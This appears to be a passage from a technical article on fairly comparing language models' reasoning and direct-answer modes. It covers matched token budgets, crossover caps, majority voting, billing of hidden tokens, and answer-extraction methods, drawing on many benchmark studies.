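Next, they matched the two modes' token use on the five benchmarks where NoThinking had lagged. They ran NoThinking first, then capped reasoning mode slightly below NoThinking's average length. If a reasoning run reached the cap, their program ended the reasoning trace and made the model answer immediately. With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, NoThinking scored 51.3% on a single attempt and reasoning mode scored 28.9%. NoThinking generally led below about 3,000 tokens. At around 3,500, reasoning mode led on a single attempt, but NoThinking led with two or more.

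Ma and colleagues matched the two modes' budgets by shortening the reasoning, while Nie and colleagues matched them by taking a vote over more direct answers. Both designs are legitimate, but they test different things. A 700-token limit cuts off many reasoning traces before they reach a conclusion, so the 28.9% probably reflects how well the model can guess from unfinished work. That is useful to someone with a 700-token limit, but it doesn't establish whether a complete trace would have justified a larger budget.

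On LiveCodeBench, however, reasoning did better on single attempts even with few tokens. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because NoThinking hardly shortened the output there. Skipping the trace saves few tokens if the model still writes nearly as much.

When each mode gets several attempts, much of NoThinking's advantage also depends on having a checker. The next table gives results for both modes with the same token cap per attempt and the same method of combining attempts.

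| Benchmark and cap per attempt | Pass@k, NoThinking | Pass@k, reasoning | Majority vote, NoThinking | Majority vote, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, 3,500 tokens | 53.7% | 40.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 tokens | 95.0% | 92.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| OlympiadBench, 3,000 tokens | 71.2% | 69.4% | 55.5% | 59.1% |

On AIME 2025, NoThinking's lead shrinks from nearly 14 points to 3.3, which is one question out of 30. On OlympiadBench, reasoning takes the lead. Ma and colleagues also tried weighting votes by the model's measured confidence. This raised NoThinking's AMC 2023 score to 85.0% and left the reasoning score at 77.5%, but reasoning still led on OlympiadBench. The method of combining attempts therefore affects the comparison and should be the same for both modes.

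The case for NoThinking is strongest on formal proofs, because Lean can identify a correct attempt. On MiniF2F, several NoThinking attempts per problem solved 36.4% of the problems with about 190,000 tokens in total, while single reasoning runs solved 34.8% with about 744,000. On ProofNet, NoThinking scored 6.9% and reasoning 5.5%, and NoThinking again used about a quarter of the tokens.

### Later evidence

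*Think or Not?* (2025) later found that skipping the reasoning trace on GSM8K and AIME 2025 saved many tokens but lowered accuracy, especially for DeepSeek-R1-32B. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' single-attempt results on mathematics when they did not limit the length.

Skipping the trace may not stop a model from reasoning, either. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes later work in which models given the NoThinking prompt sometimes reasoned anyway. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) observes that researchers usually take surface signs, such as a missing trace or a short output, as evidence that a model didn't reason. Counting every output token, including those outside the trace, at least keeps the tokens used for such reasoning in the comparison.

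*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 with its non-reasoning model V3. With equal token budgets, the reasoning and non-reasoning versions had similar pass@k scores on MATH-500, but reasoning had more of an advantage on the AIME exams. The paper suggests that the AIME problems may need more reasoning, or that the models may have seen fewer of them during training. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k answers is correct, so the comparison doesn't show whether several direct answers would be as useful as one reasoning run to a user who has no checker.

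On some tasks, extra direct answers are a poor substitute for written-out reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on tasks with many steps. At each turn, it sampled enough direct answers from a Gemma 3 model to match the average token count of the same model's written-out reasoning, then took a majority vote. Voting helped only slightly and fell far short of written-out reasoning.

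A plausible explanation is that the direct answers were too short to include the necessary working, and voting can't supply a calculation that none of the attempts carried out. By contrast, the direct answers in Nie and colleagues' successful vote averaged 537 tokens, enough for a worked solution to many of the problems. Majority voting is therefore likely to be a stronger alternative to reasoning mode when the direct answers already show their working.

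More recent experiments include such a baseline from the start. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) studies how reasoning changes the way models interpret words such as "some" and "or", and compares its results with several alternatives that keep reasoning off. One is a majority vote matched for token use. In others, the same model is asked to work step by step in its visible reply.

### Tokens that the usual count leaves out

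Evaluators who match token use usually count only the tokens the model generates. This leaves out the tokens a call reads when its input includes another call's output. Nie and colleagues built IRIS+, which tries a direct answer first and switches to reasoning if that answer reaches its token cap. If the reasoning trace is also too long, a second call reads the unfinished trace and writes an answer. IRIS+ scored 78.8% on MATH-500 with 2,645 generated tokens per problem, slightly fewer than the five-answer vote used.

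The later call also had to read an average of 1,286 tokens that the model had already written. Including them raises the total for IRIS+ to 3,931, 46% more than the 2,685 that the vote generated. Reading a token takes fewer resources than generating one, because the model can process a whole prompt in parallel. Counting both equally therefore overstates what IRIS+ uses, but leaving out the re-read tokens understates it. IRIS+ uses less than the vote only if reading a token takes less than about 3% of the resources needed to generate one, ignoring the short question that every call has to read.

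Some studies also leave some generated tokens out of the count. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared one long trace with several shorter ones and counted only reasoning tokens. With a nominal budget of 24,000 tokens on AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 66.7% with a single trace, 63.3% with a vote over three, and 80.0% when a fourth call combined three attempts into one answer. The exam has 30 questions, so the best method answered four more correctly than the single trace.

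With reasoning off, this method of counting lists every arrangement at zero tokens. It treats one direct answer and a vote over three as equal, although the vote needed three times as many calls and raised the score from 23.3% to 33.3%. The 24,000 tokens were also a minimum. If the model tried to stop reasoning too early, the program inserted the word "Wait" to make it continue, so the model could have used more. A fair comparison needs the measured total of reasoning and visible tokens from every call.

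With most commercial models, that total depends on the provider's count of hidden reasoning tokens. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that providers could overstate this count, as well as the number of calls in systems that make many hidden model calls. Researchers have proposed several ways to audit the counts. *CoIn* (2025) uses a trusted third party, and detected inflated counts with a success rate of up to 94.7%. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) predicts the length of the hidden reasoning from the prompt and the answer.

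*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest provider could get past both audits, because the audits rely on evidence the provider controls. The paper did not accuse any company of doing this. A buyer can still use the reported count to compare prices, since it determines the bill. A researcher who needs to know the actual compute is better off running an open-weight model and counting the tokens directly.

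### Matching time and money

A reasoning trace delays the reply because the model has to generate the trace first, one token at a time. *HyperThink* identifies this as the main reason reasoning mode is slow. Separate direct answers don't depend on one another, so a system with enough hardware can generate them at the same time.

Matching time can favour direct answers much more than matching tokens does, because several direct answers can run side by side. If the five answers in Nie and colleagues' vote run this way, the user waits for no more than 1,024 tokens in sequence, while the single reasoning run averaged 2,567. When Nie and colleagues capped reasoning at 1,024 tokens, in a separate run on other hardware, reasoning scored 18.0%, compared with 76.6% for the vote.

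Ma and colleagues used the same idea to compare latency, which they measured as the number of tokens in the longest attempt rather than in seconds. On OlympiadBench, NoThinking with several parallel attempts scored 55.8%, while a single reasoning run of unrestricted length scored 54.1% with nine times the latency. This measure leaves out any slowdown from parallel attempts competing for the same processors on a busy server. Someone choosing a mode for a product should therefore time complete requests under realistic load, including any time spent checking or combining the answers.

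Matching money is much like matching tokens when both modes use the same model and the prompts are short, but it can be very different when the prompts are long. *TimeStampEval* puts the cost of 800 reasoning tokens at $0.002, at $2.50 per million. The prompts in that test included transcripts of around 100,000 tokens. Even if an input token cost a tenth as much as an output token, reading the transcript would cost more than ten times as much as the reasoning. Five direct answers would then cost far more than one reasoning run, unless the provider charged less for repeated input.

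Many providers offer such a discount by caching, or storing, the parts of a prompt that stay the same between requests. *TimeStampEval* found that this could make prompts with the question at the end appear cheaper, because the unchanged transcript came first. Similarly, if an evaluator runs one mode immediately after the other, the second could appear cheaper because it reuses the first one's cache. The evaluator can avoid this by turning caching off or by pricing both modes at the same cached or uncached rate.

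A buyer without a fixed budget can instead calculate how many extra tokens each additional correct answer takes. On MATH-500, replacing one direct answer with a vote over five took about 25,000 extra tokens per additional problem solved, while replacing it with a reasoning run took about 78,000. The second figure is especially uncertain because it is based on a gain of only 12 problems out of 500.

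## Choosing token caps and finding where the modes cross

The 12-problem gain from reasoning on MATH-500 was measured with a cap of 4,096 tokens. With a cap of 2,048, Nie and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B was 13.6 points less accurate in reasoning mode than in direct-answer mode (54.8% compared with 68.4%). Two evaluators using these different caps would reach opposite conclusions about the same model and questions.

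The evaluator can avoid this problem with a sweep, running both modes at several token caps and plotting accuracy against the cap. The direct-answer curve usually rises early and levels off, because direct answers are short. The reasoning curve starts lower and keeps rising for longer. If it ends up higher, the curves cross at the crossover cap, where the two modes are equally accurate.

### Running a sweep

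The caps should fit the lengths of the model's own replies. To find these lengths, the evaluator can run both modes on a few dozen questions that won't be in the final test, with a cap so high that replies rarely reach it, and record the length of each reply. *DiffAdapt* (2025), which adjusts the amount of reasoning to a question's difficulty, used a pilot cap of about 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-4B's longest replies were about 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on AIME 2024, and *DiffAdapt* used those lengths as the caps.

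The longest reply in a pilot is an unreliable basis for a cap because a single trace stuck in a loop can inflate it, and a small pilot can miss the longest traces. A pilot of 50 questions has a 36% chance of including none of the longest 2% of traces. Percentiles are steadier, so a sensible sweep has one cap well below the median trace length, one near the median, one that lets about 90% of traces finish and one that lets nearly all of them finish. Someone choosing a mode for a product should also test the product's own cap.

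Doubling the cap at each step covers this range with few runs. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, Nie and colleagues found a median trace length of 540 tokens, and 92.8% of runs finished within 2,048 tokens, so caps of 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 would suit that model and benchmark.

A pilot with a low cap can't supply these percentiles, because a truncated run shows only that the full trace would have been longer than the cap. Truncation also makes average lengths misleadingly low. The same model's reasoning runs on GSM8K averaged 255 tokens under a cap of 256, 460 under 512 and 744 under 2,048.

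Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, recommends setting the highest cap by raising it on a separate set of questions until almost no runs hit it and the score is within a chosen tolerance of its plateau. The lowest cap matters too. The sweep in *TimeStampEval* started at 1,000 reasoning tokens, more than the model usually used, so it could not have found a crossover.

Copying caps from another study is risky even when the model and benchmark are the same. Verma also ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, apparently in direct-answer mode, and got 51.6% with a cap of 256 tokens, while Nie and colleagues got 87.5%. The cap cut off 59.2% of Verma's runs but only 11.2% of Nie and colleagues'. Verma's set-up evidently produced longer replies, perhaps because of the prompt. With a cap of 512 tokens, the scores were close, at 92.0% and 93.1%.

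All the points on a curve should also come from one set-up. Nie and colleagues ran reasoning mode on MATH-500 twice with a cap of 2,048 tokens, using different hardware and random seeds, and scored 54.8% and 44.0%. A curve that mixed runs from the two set-ups could bend for reasons unrelated to the cap.

One long run per question can often replace a separate run at every cap. The model normally isn't told about a hard cap, so its output under a cap of 512 tokens should match the first 512 tokens of its output under a cap of 8,192. The evaluator can save the long output, cut it off at each lower cap and apply the usual answer extraction to each shortened output. This takes less compute and removes chance differences between caps. Settings that change how the model reasons, such as effort levels, still need separate runs.

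The plot is easiest to read with the caps on a doubling scale and the share of finished runs below the accuracy curves. Unless the caps are closely spaced, the crossing point should be reported as an interval, such as "between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens", because the sweep doesn't show where in that interval the curves meet.

### Crossovers on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard

Nie and colleagues swept both modes of Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and on 1,187 questions from five BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

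| Cap (tokens) | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard, direct | BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% | 49.9% | 16.6% |
| 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 45.8% |
| 1,024 | not tabulated | not tabulated | 75.1% | 73.6% |
| 2,048 | about 93% | 93.1% | 75.1% | 86.0% |

On GSM8K, direct answers lead reasoning by 69.5 points at a cap of 256 tokens and by 36.2 at 512, and the modes are level at about 2,048. The paper mentions a gap of 28.2 points at 1,024, so the modes would cross above that cap.

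On BIG-Bench Hard, direct answers lead by 33.3 points at 256 tokens and trail by 11.0 at 2,048. At 1,024 they lead by only 1.4 points, so the curves probably cross soon after that, at around 1,100 tokens if accuracy changes steadily between 1,024 and 2,048. This crossover comes earlier than the one on GSM8K in Nie and colleagues' own figures, although they describe it as later and take it as a sign that harder tasks need larger caps. Harder tasks may well need longer traces, but direct answers also level off at a much lower score on BIG-Bench Hard, so reasoning mode can match them at a lower accuracy.

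The five tasks differ widely. In the next table, a positive number means that direct answers lead.

| Task | Lead at a low cap | Lead at 2,048 tokens | Where reasoning overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking shuffled objects | +88.0 (cap 256) | −4.4 | between 1,024 and 2,048 |
| Boolean expressions | +36.8 (cap 256) | −12.4 | around 512 |
| Causal judgement | +25.7 (cap 256) | +3.7 | not by 2,048 |
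| Logical deduction | +23.6 (cap 512) | −8.4 | by 2,048 |
| Date understanding | +15.6 (cap 256) | about −30 | by 1,024 |

An average over the tasks could mislead someone who cares about one of them. At 1,024 tokens, direct answers are slightly ahead overall, but on date understanding they trail by 16.4 points (52.8% compared with 69.2%).

Nie and colleagues suggest that reasoning never overtakes direct answering on causal judgement because its traces are particularly long there. They may be right, but they don't report what share of runs finished on this task. Reasoning might not help there, in which case a larger cap would make no difference. The remaining gap is also small, about 7 questions out of 187.

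### Crossovers in other models

The pattern also appears outside Qwen's text models. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for a model that reads images on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures. Direct answers scored 68.9%. Reasoning scored 61.6% with 1,024 tokens, 67.7% with about 2,000, 72.3% with 4,000, 75.2% with 8,000 and 76.0% with 16,000. The crossover is therefore between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, close to the 3,000 to 3,500 tokens at which Ma and colleagues saw reasoning overtake direct answers on a mathematics benchmark.

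*HyperThink* compares direct answers with limited and unlimited reasoning in three small models from different developers. Direct answers usually beat limited reasoning and lose to unlimited reasoning, so the crossover usually falls between the two budgets. On the LiveCodeBench programming test, Olmo-3-7B scored 2.6% with limited reasoning, 40.4% with direct answers and 76.9% with unlimited reasoning. The limited runs used little more than half as much computation as the direct ones, which partly explains their low score. The GSM8K result for Qwen3-0.6B is better evidence that direct answers can beat limited reasoning, because limited reasoning used 23% more computation but scored 36.2%, compared with 58.8% for direct answers.

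Some curves may never cross. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 78.9% using about 379 tokens per question. Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to reason, scored 72.2% using about 6,066 tokens, and 53.5% when limited to 1,024. These are separate checkpoints, so the gap could come from the training rather than the reasoning trace. An evaluator should still be prepared to report that reasoning did not match direct answering at any cap tested.

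Nie and colleagues argue that larger models need larger caps. With a 512-token cap on GSM8K, reasoning mode scored 56.9% in their 8B model, 15.5% in a 9B model and 18.4% in a 27B model, while direct answers scored between 93% and 96% in all three. With a 4,096-token cap, the 27B model still scored lower with reasoning (87.5%) than without it (98.0%).

However, the 8B model belongs to the Qwen3 generation and the other two to Qwen3.5. The two Qwen3.5 models differ threefold in size but have almost the same gap between modes, 77.7 and 77.1 points. In a smaller test, Qwen3-32B, from the same generation as the 8B model, scored 60.0% with reasoning at 512 tokens, and its two modes tied at 2,048. The test used only 120 questions at the first cap and 40 at the second. Even so, the results fit a difference between generations better than an effect of size. The newer models seem to write longer traces,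 with a median of 993 tokens for the 9B model.

### Splitting the score into finished and truncated runs

A short calculation explains why the curves cross where they do. At any cap b, each reasoning run either finishes or gets truncated. The total number of correct answers is the number from finished runs plus the number from truncated runs. Dividing by the number of runs gives

A(b) = F(b) × C(b) + (1 − F(b)) × T(b)

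Here A is overall accuracy, F is the share of runs that finish, C is the accuracy of the finished runs and T is the accuracy of the truncated ones.

With a cap of 512 tokens on GSM8K, 37.4% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning runs finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. Of the 62.6% that did not finish, 31.8% were marked correct. Overall accuracy was 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 37.0% + 19.9% = 56.9%. More than a third of that score therefore comes from truncated runs and depends on how the evaluator recovers answers from them.

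The definition of "finished" affects these figures. Nie and colleagues counted a run as finished only if it used less than 95% of the cap. Counting every run that stopped before the cap would have raised the finished share from 37.4% to 41.3%. The formula works with either definition, as long as all three quantities use the same one. Most serving software records why each run stopped, and that record is a better guide than either threshold.

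At the crossover cap, A equals the direct-answer score, D. Setting them equal and solving for F gives the share of reasoning runs that must finish:

F = (D − T) / (C − T)

On GSM8K at a 512-token cap, finished runs score 99.0% and truncated runs 31.8%, while direct answers score 93.1%. With these values, reasoning would match direct answering if (93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8), or 91%, of its runs finished. In the actual runs, the modes were level at 2,048 tokens, where 92.8% finished. On BIG-Bench Hard, finished runs score 95.0% and truncated runs 27.5% at 512 tokens, and direct answers level off at 75.1%. Only about 71% of runs need to finish there, which helps explain why reasoning overtakes direct answering at a lower cap.

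A rougher version counts every truncated run as wrong, so F is D divided by C. For GSM8K this gives 94%, so the estimated crossover cap is the length that 94% of traces stay within. The evaluator needs only trace lengths from a pilot, the accuracy at which direct answers level off and an estimate of the accuracy of finished runs. The estimated cap will tend to be too high because some truncated runs are marked correct.

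If direct answers are more accurate than finished reasoning runs, the formula requires more than 100% of runs to finish, so there is no crossover. That conclusion is safe only at a cap where nearly all runs finish, because the accuracy of finished runs can change as the cap rises.

### How well the formula predicts

Nie and colleagues list predicted accuracies beside observed ones, and several match exactly, such as GSM8K at 256 tokens, where both are 18.0%. The formula is an identity, so the two numbers have to agree when F, C and T all come from the same runs as the observed score. These matches therefore aren't evidence for a theory. A real test uses C and T from one cap to predict the score at another, given the share of runs that finish there.

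On BIG-Bench Hard, values measured at 512 tokens predicted the score to within 4.3 points at 1,024 tokens and 0.8 points at 2,048. On MATH-500, the prediction from values measured at 1,024 tokens was off by about 12 points at 2,048.

The prediction fails on MATH-500, where it is 11.6 points too low. At 1,024 tokens, only one run in 500 (0.2%) finished. It was correct, so C was 100%. The truncated runs were 17.8% accurate. At 2,048 tokens, 17.8% of the runs finished (the matching figures are a coincidence), so the prediction is 0.178 × 100% + 0.822 × 17.8% = 32.4%. The actual score was 44.0%.

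Both accuracies had changed. Finished runs were only 78.7% accurate at the higher cap, which lowered the score by 3.8 points relative to the prediction. Truncated runs were 36.5% accurate, about twice as accurate as before, which raised the score by 15.4 points.

As the cap rises, truncated runs can become more accurate because a longer piece of a trace is more likely to contain the right answer for the extractor to find. Finished runs can become less accurate because traces for easy questions tend to finish under low caps, and a higher cap adds traces for harder questions.

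C falls more for some models than for others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts several models' MATH-500 traces by length and divides them into tenths. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaks at 93.3% in the third and fourth tenths and drops to 44.4% in the longest, so letting that last tenth finish could add at most about 4.4 points to the model's overall score. Accuracy drops less for QwQ-32B, by about 27 points, and hardly changes with length for Qwen3. A forecast that assumes a constant C should therefore be more accurate for Qwen3 than for DeepSeek-R1.

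Nie and colleagues also drew 20 random pilots of 50 GSM8K questions each and used them to predict accuracy across the sweep. The predictions were typically off by about 3.5 points, which is accurate enough for placing the caps but too rough for choosing between modes a few points apart. The formula is best used to find the likely crossover before measuring both modes at two or three caps close to it.

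### Rankings that depend on the cap

The cap can also change which model scores highest. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open-weight models at seven caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens. Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b write reasoning traces, while Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answer directly, though the prompt asked all four to work step by step. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Truncated runs counted as wrong. The table shows the highest-scoring model at four of the caps.

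| Benchmark | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 70B, 62.4% | gpt-oss, 79.2% | gpt-oss, 92.3% | gpt-oss, 94.9% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 70B, 21.3% | Llama 70B, 49.4% | Llama 70B, 63.3% | gpt-oss, 70.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Llama 8B, 7.1% | Llama 8B, 21.2% | Llama 70B, 40.9% | gpt-oss, 51.0% |

Chance can't explain the reversal on GSM8K, because Llama 70B's lead at 256 tokens and gpt-oss's lead from 1,024 tokens upwards are both far too large. On the other two benchmarks, gpt-oss's lead at 4,096 tokens could easily be chance (p = 0.11 on MATH-500 and 0.89 on GPQA-Diamond). Llama 8B's lead on GPQA-Diamond has little to do with knowledge of science, because random guessing would score 25%. It probably led because more of its replies reached an answer before the cap.

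Even the highest cap, 4,096 tokens, was too low for Qwen3-32B, which hit it on 59.7% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, compared with 0.5% for Llama 70B. The order could change again at a higher cap.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found questions that a model answered correctly at one cap and wrongly at a higher one. These made up 3.6% to 25.8% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark. Truncation caused some of them. When they excluded truncated runs, the share fell from 11.7% to 3.3% for Qwen on GSM8K, but only from 25.8% to 19.1% for Llama 8B on GPQA-Diamond. They conclude that the models overthink, meaning that extra tokens lead them away from a correct answer.

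That conclusion doesn't follow for runs that finished at both caps. The models ran at temperature 0 and the prompts did not mention the cap, so a reply that finishes in 400 tokens under a cap of 512 should be identical under a cap of 4,096. If the answers differ, something other than the cap must have changed.

Small differences in hardware or software are a more likely cause. Verma found that changing one component of the serving software altered the text of 39% to 55% of replies. Nie and colleagues compared two runs of direct answers at the same cap of 1,024 tokens and found that the answers to 29 of 200 questions were right in one run and wrong in the other. Llama 8B, whose requests went to three providers, accounts for 712 of the 1,193 right-to-wrong changes between finished runs. The number of providers can't fully explain these changes, though, since Qwen used two and accounts for only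 78.

To find out whether extra tokens do harm, the evaluator would have to repeat the runs at a single cap and see how many answers change anyway. Guedes de Souza and Panisson don't report such a baseline. Cutting one long run at each cap would avoid this variation, because a reply that finished under one cap would be identical at every higher cap.

### Small caps and current models

The caps in these sweeps would be very tight for some newer models. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026), Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 9,361 tokens per question on AIME 2025, more than twice the 4,096 at which the sweeps of Qwen3-8B ended.

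Some of the paper's other scores probably reflect the cap more than the model. A trillion-parameter Kimi model and an 80B Qwen model both averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME 2025 and answered nothing correctly, as one would expect if every run had hit a 2,048-token cap. But GPT-5.4-Mini averaged only 589 tokens on MATH-500 and scored 88.6%, so a model's release date is a poor guide to the cap it needs.

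Even for Qwen3-8B, a cap of 4,096 tokens was low. Zeng and colleagues tested an 8B Qwen model, apparently the same one, with a cap of 8,192. It scored 89.2% on MATH-500 using an average of 4,412 tokens, compared with the 71.0% that Nie and colleagues measured at a cap of 4,096. The set-ups differ, but reasoning accuracy was probably still rising steeply at the end of Nie and colleagues' sweep, so the 2.4-point lead at 4,096 probably understates what reasoning can add on that benchmark. On AIME 2025, the 8B model averaged 7,737 tokens, so many of its runs must have hit the 8,192 cap.

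The formula is arithmetic, so it applies to any model, and the method of choosing caps from a pilot does too. A crossover at 2,048 tokens does not generalize, because it depends on the benchmark, the prompt and the length of the model's traces. The pilot may need a cap of 32,000 tokens or more for a frontier model on hard problems.

Many of the newest models don't let users turn reasoning off, so the sweep has to compare a low effort level with a high one. The curves for the two levels can also cross, because higher effort usually produces longer traces, which a tight cap truncates more often. Each effort level needs its own pilot.

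For many products, the real token cap will exceed the length of nearly every trace at either setting, so it will truncate few runs. The buyer can then choose between the settings by weighing accuracy against token use.

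## Giving both modes the same help in answer recovery

When a high cap lets nearly every run finish, a program still has to find the answer in the output, and some programs use much more thorough methods than others. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode scored 3.3% on GSM8K when their program accepted only a few exact phrases, and 95.0% when the program prompted the model to state its answer again. An evaluator who uses a more thorough method in one mode than in the other could easily mistake the extra help for an effect of reasoning.

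### Six levels of help

The table lists the usual methods, from the least help to the most.

| Level | How the program gets an answer | Extra tokens | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit marker | Accepts only a set phrase, such as "Final answer:" | None | Rejects correct answers in any other form |
| Looser patterns | Also accepts boxes and phrases such as "the answer is" | None | Picks up an answer that the model considered and then dropped |
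| Last number or letter | Takes the last one in the output | None | Credits a stray number or letter that happens to be right |
| Forced answer | Closes the trace and makes the model complete a phrase such as "Final answer:" | A few to a few dozen, sometimes plus re-reading the trace | Credits a lucky guess from unfinished work |
| Separate answer call | Sends the question and the trace back to the same model with reasoning off | Up to several hundred, plus re-reading the trace | Credits a fresh solution that owes nothing to the trace |
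| Another model as reader | Sends the question and the trace to a different model | Whatever the reader uses, at its own price | Credits what the reader already knew |

Pattern matching doesn't require running the model again, so an evaluator can apply the marker, the looser patterns and the last-number rule to the same saved outputs. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), a study of models that reason past a correct answer, stored its raw outputs before extracting anything. It also repeated one analysis with a different extraction model to test whether the result depended on that choice.

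A forced answer takes few tokens to generate. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* closes the trace, starts the reply with "The final answer is" and an opening box, and allows 64 tokens. Re-reading the trace may take more computation than generating the answer, and a new request to a commercial model usually involves re-reading it. An evaluator who runs the model locally can avoid this step. *ThinkJev* (2026) copies the model's stored state at several points in one trace, adds a sentence that ends the reasoning, and reads an answer from each copy. A single run therefore provides a forced answer at every cap.

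Both modes should get the same levels of help, and any extra tokens should count towards the mode that used them. The report should give both modes' scores at each level. If reasoning mode leads only when a program forces its answers, a product that doesn't force them won't benefit from that lead.

Ma and colleagues followed the first part of this rule by forcing an answer in either mode when a run reached its limit. Runs probably reached the limit more often in reasoning mode, because its limit was slightly below the average length of the NoThinking replies. Reporting the scores with and without forced answers would show how much each mode gained from them.

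Some outputs yield no answer at any level. If the measure is accuracy, the evaluator should count them as wrong in both modes. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* left them out of its accuracy figures because they reflected failures of the models and not of the extraction program, but that seems a better reason to count them as wrong. The choice made little difference there, since the program found an answer in 98.7% of 500 hand-checked replies. But just over half of the failures were extremely long replies or endless repetition, which are likely to be more common in reasoning mode.

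Missing answers can also make a mode look better if the measure counts errors. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested how often a model settles on a wrong answer, such as walking to a car wash and leaving the car behind. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, reasoning mode appeared to make this mistake less often. But 35 reasoning runs had not settled on any answer, and the cap had cut off 31 of them mid-trace. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, every run finished and the apparent benefit of reasoning disappeared.

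### Extraction rules and answer regeneration

Jo and colleagues tested five open-weight models on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge. Three were Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other two, R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen3-8B, were smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to reason like its R1 model. All five had a cap of 4,096 tokens.

They compared five extraction rules. One accepted only a few exact phrases, and another accepted many variations on them. A third took the last option letter in brackets, and a fourth took the last capital letter standing alone. The fifth relied on telling the model in advance to answer in a set format, so it changed the prompt as well as the extraction.

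The models' ranking depended on the rule. Among the Qwen3 models, the 8B came first under the strict phrase rule, followed by the 32B and the 14B. Under the looser phrase rule, the 14B came first and the 8B last. Under the bracketed-letter rule, the three ranked in reverse order of size.

Some of the errors are easy to understand. A model may box the text of the chosen option instead of the option's letter, and a rule that expects a letter rejects it. Some questions ask which statement is *not* correct, so a rule that searches for the word "correct" can pick up a statement the model has ruled out.

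Unfinished traces show the trade-off between missing answers and crediting lucky guesses. On Qwen3-14B's unfinished MMLU runs, the looser phrase rule found an answer in 56% of cases, and 60% of those answers were right. On Qwen3-8B's unfinished runs, the last-letter rule found an answer in 96% of cases, but only 44% were right. This isn't a clean comparison, because the models differ as well as the rules. But a last-letter rule will nearly always find a letter, and a random letter is right a quarter of the time.

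Jo and colleagues propose a separate answer call, which they name answer regeneration. With reasoning off, the program sends the model the original prompt and the model's whole output, followed by "Answer:". On a multiple-choice test, the program can then compare the probabilities the model gives the option letters. The next table shows the MMLU results alongside each model's best score under the extraction rules and its score without reasoning.

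| Model | Direct answers | Reasoning, best extraction rule | Reasoning, regenerated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78.4% | 82.1% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.7% | 83.8% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2% | 82.1% | 83.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.0% | 64.8% | 68.8% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 66.2% | 77.6% | 80.7% |

Regeneration raised every score and put the Qwen3 models in order of size. It also more than doubled the apparent benefit of reasoning for Qwen3-32B, from 3.7 points to 8.7. The larger figure is probably fairer, because regeneration gives both modes much the same final step. Without it, Jo and colleagues scored direct answers by comparing the probabilities of the options, which always gives a readable answer, but used extraction rules for reasoning mode, which could fail to find one.

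Most of Qwen3-32B's five-point gain must have come from runs that finished reasoning. Only 2.8% of its runs ended mid-trace, and 37.1% of those already counted as correct under the best extraction rule, so getting all the rest right would have added only 1.8 points. In the finished runs, the rule presumably failed to find the answer or extracted the wrong one, or the model gave a different answer when asked again. Jo and colleagues checked 300 outputs, from three models, for which the two methods disagreed. They found that the regenerated answer matched a human reading of the trace far more often than the extracted one did.

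They acknowledge that regeneration needs an extra call for every question and can contradict an answer the model has clearly stated. It also isn't always the best method. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 91.1% with regeneration and 91.9% with the looser phrase rule.

The model may also answer correctly without using the trace. Qwen3-32B gets 78.4% on MMLU with no trace, so an answer call would often succeed even if the trace were useless. However, in the same paper, three models with about a billion parameters or fewer read Qwen3-32B's traces and gave the final answers, and they still scored between 86.3% and 86.9%. Models that small know far less than Qwen3-32B, so they must have taken most of the answers from the traces.

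### Forcing an answer from an unfinished trace

Some models are hard to test without forced answers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the 4B reasoning versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 sometimes reasoned indefinitely and never answered. The models scored close to zero without a limit on reasoning, so the evaluators ended it after 32,000 tokens, a limit they describe as generous but arbitrary.

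Forcing a model to answer early can even raise its score while saving tokens. *ThinkBit* (2026) tested a heavily compressed Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500. The model scored 27.8% when allowed to finish on its own within 32,000 tokens, and 41.4% when forced to answer after 1,000 reasoning tokens.

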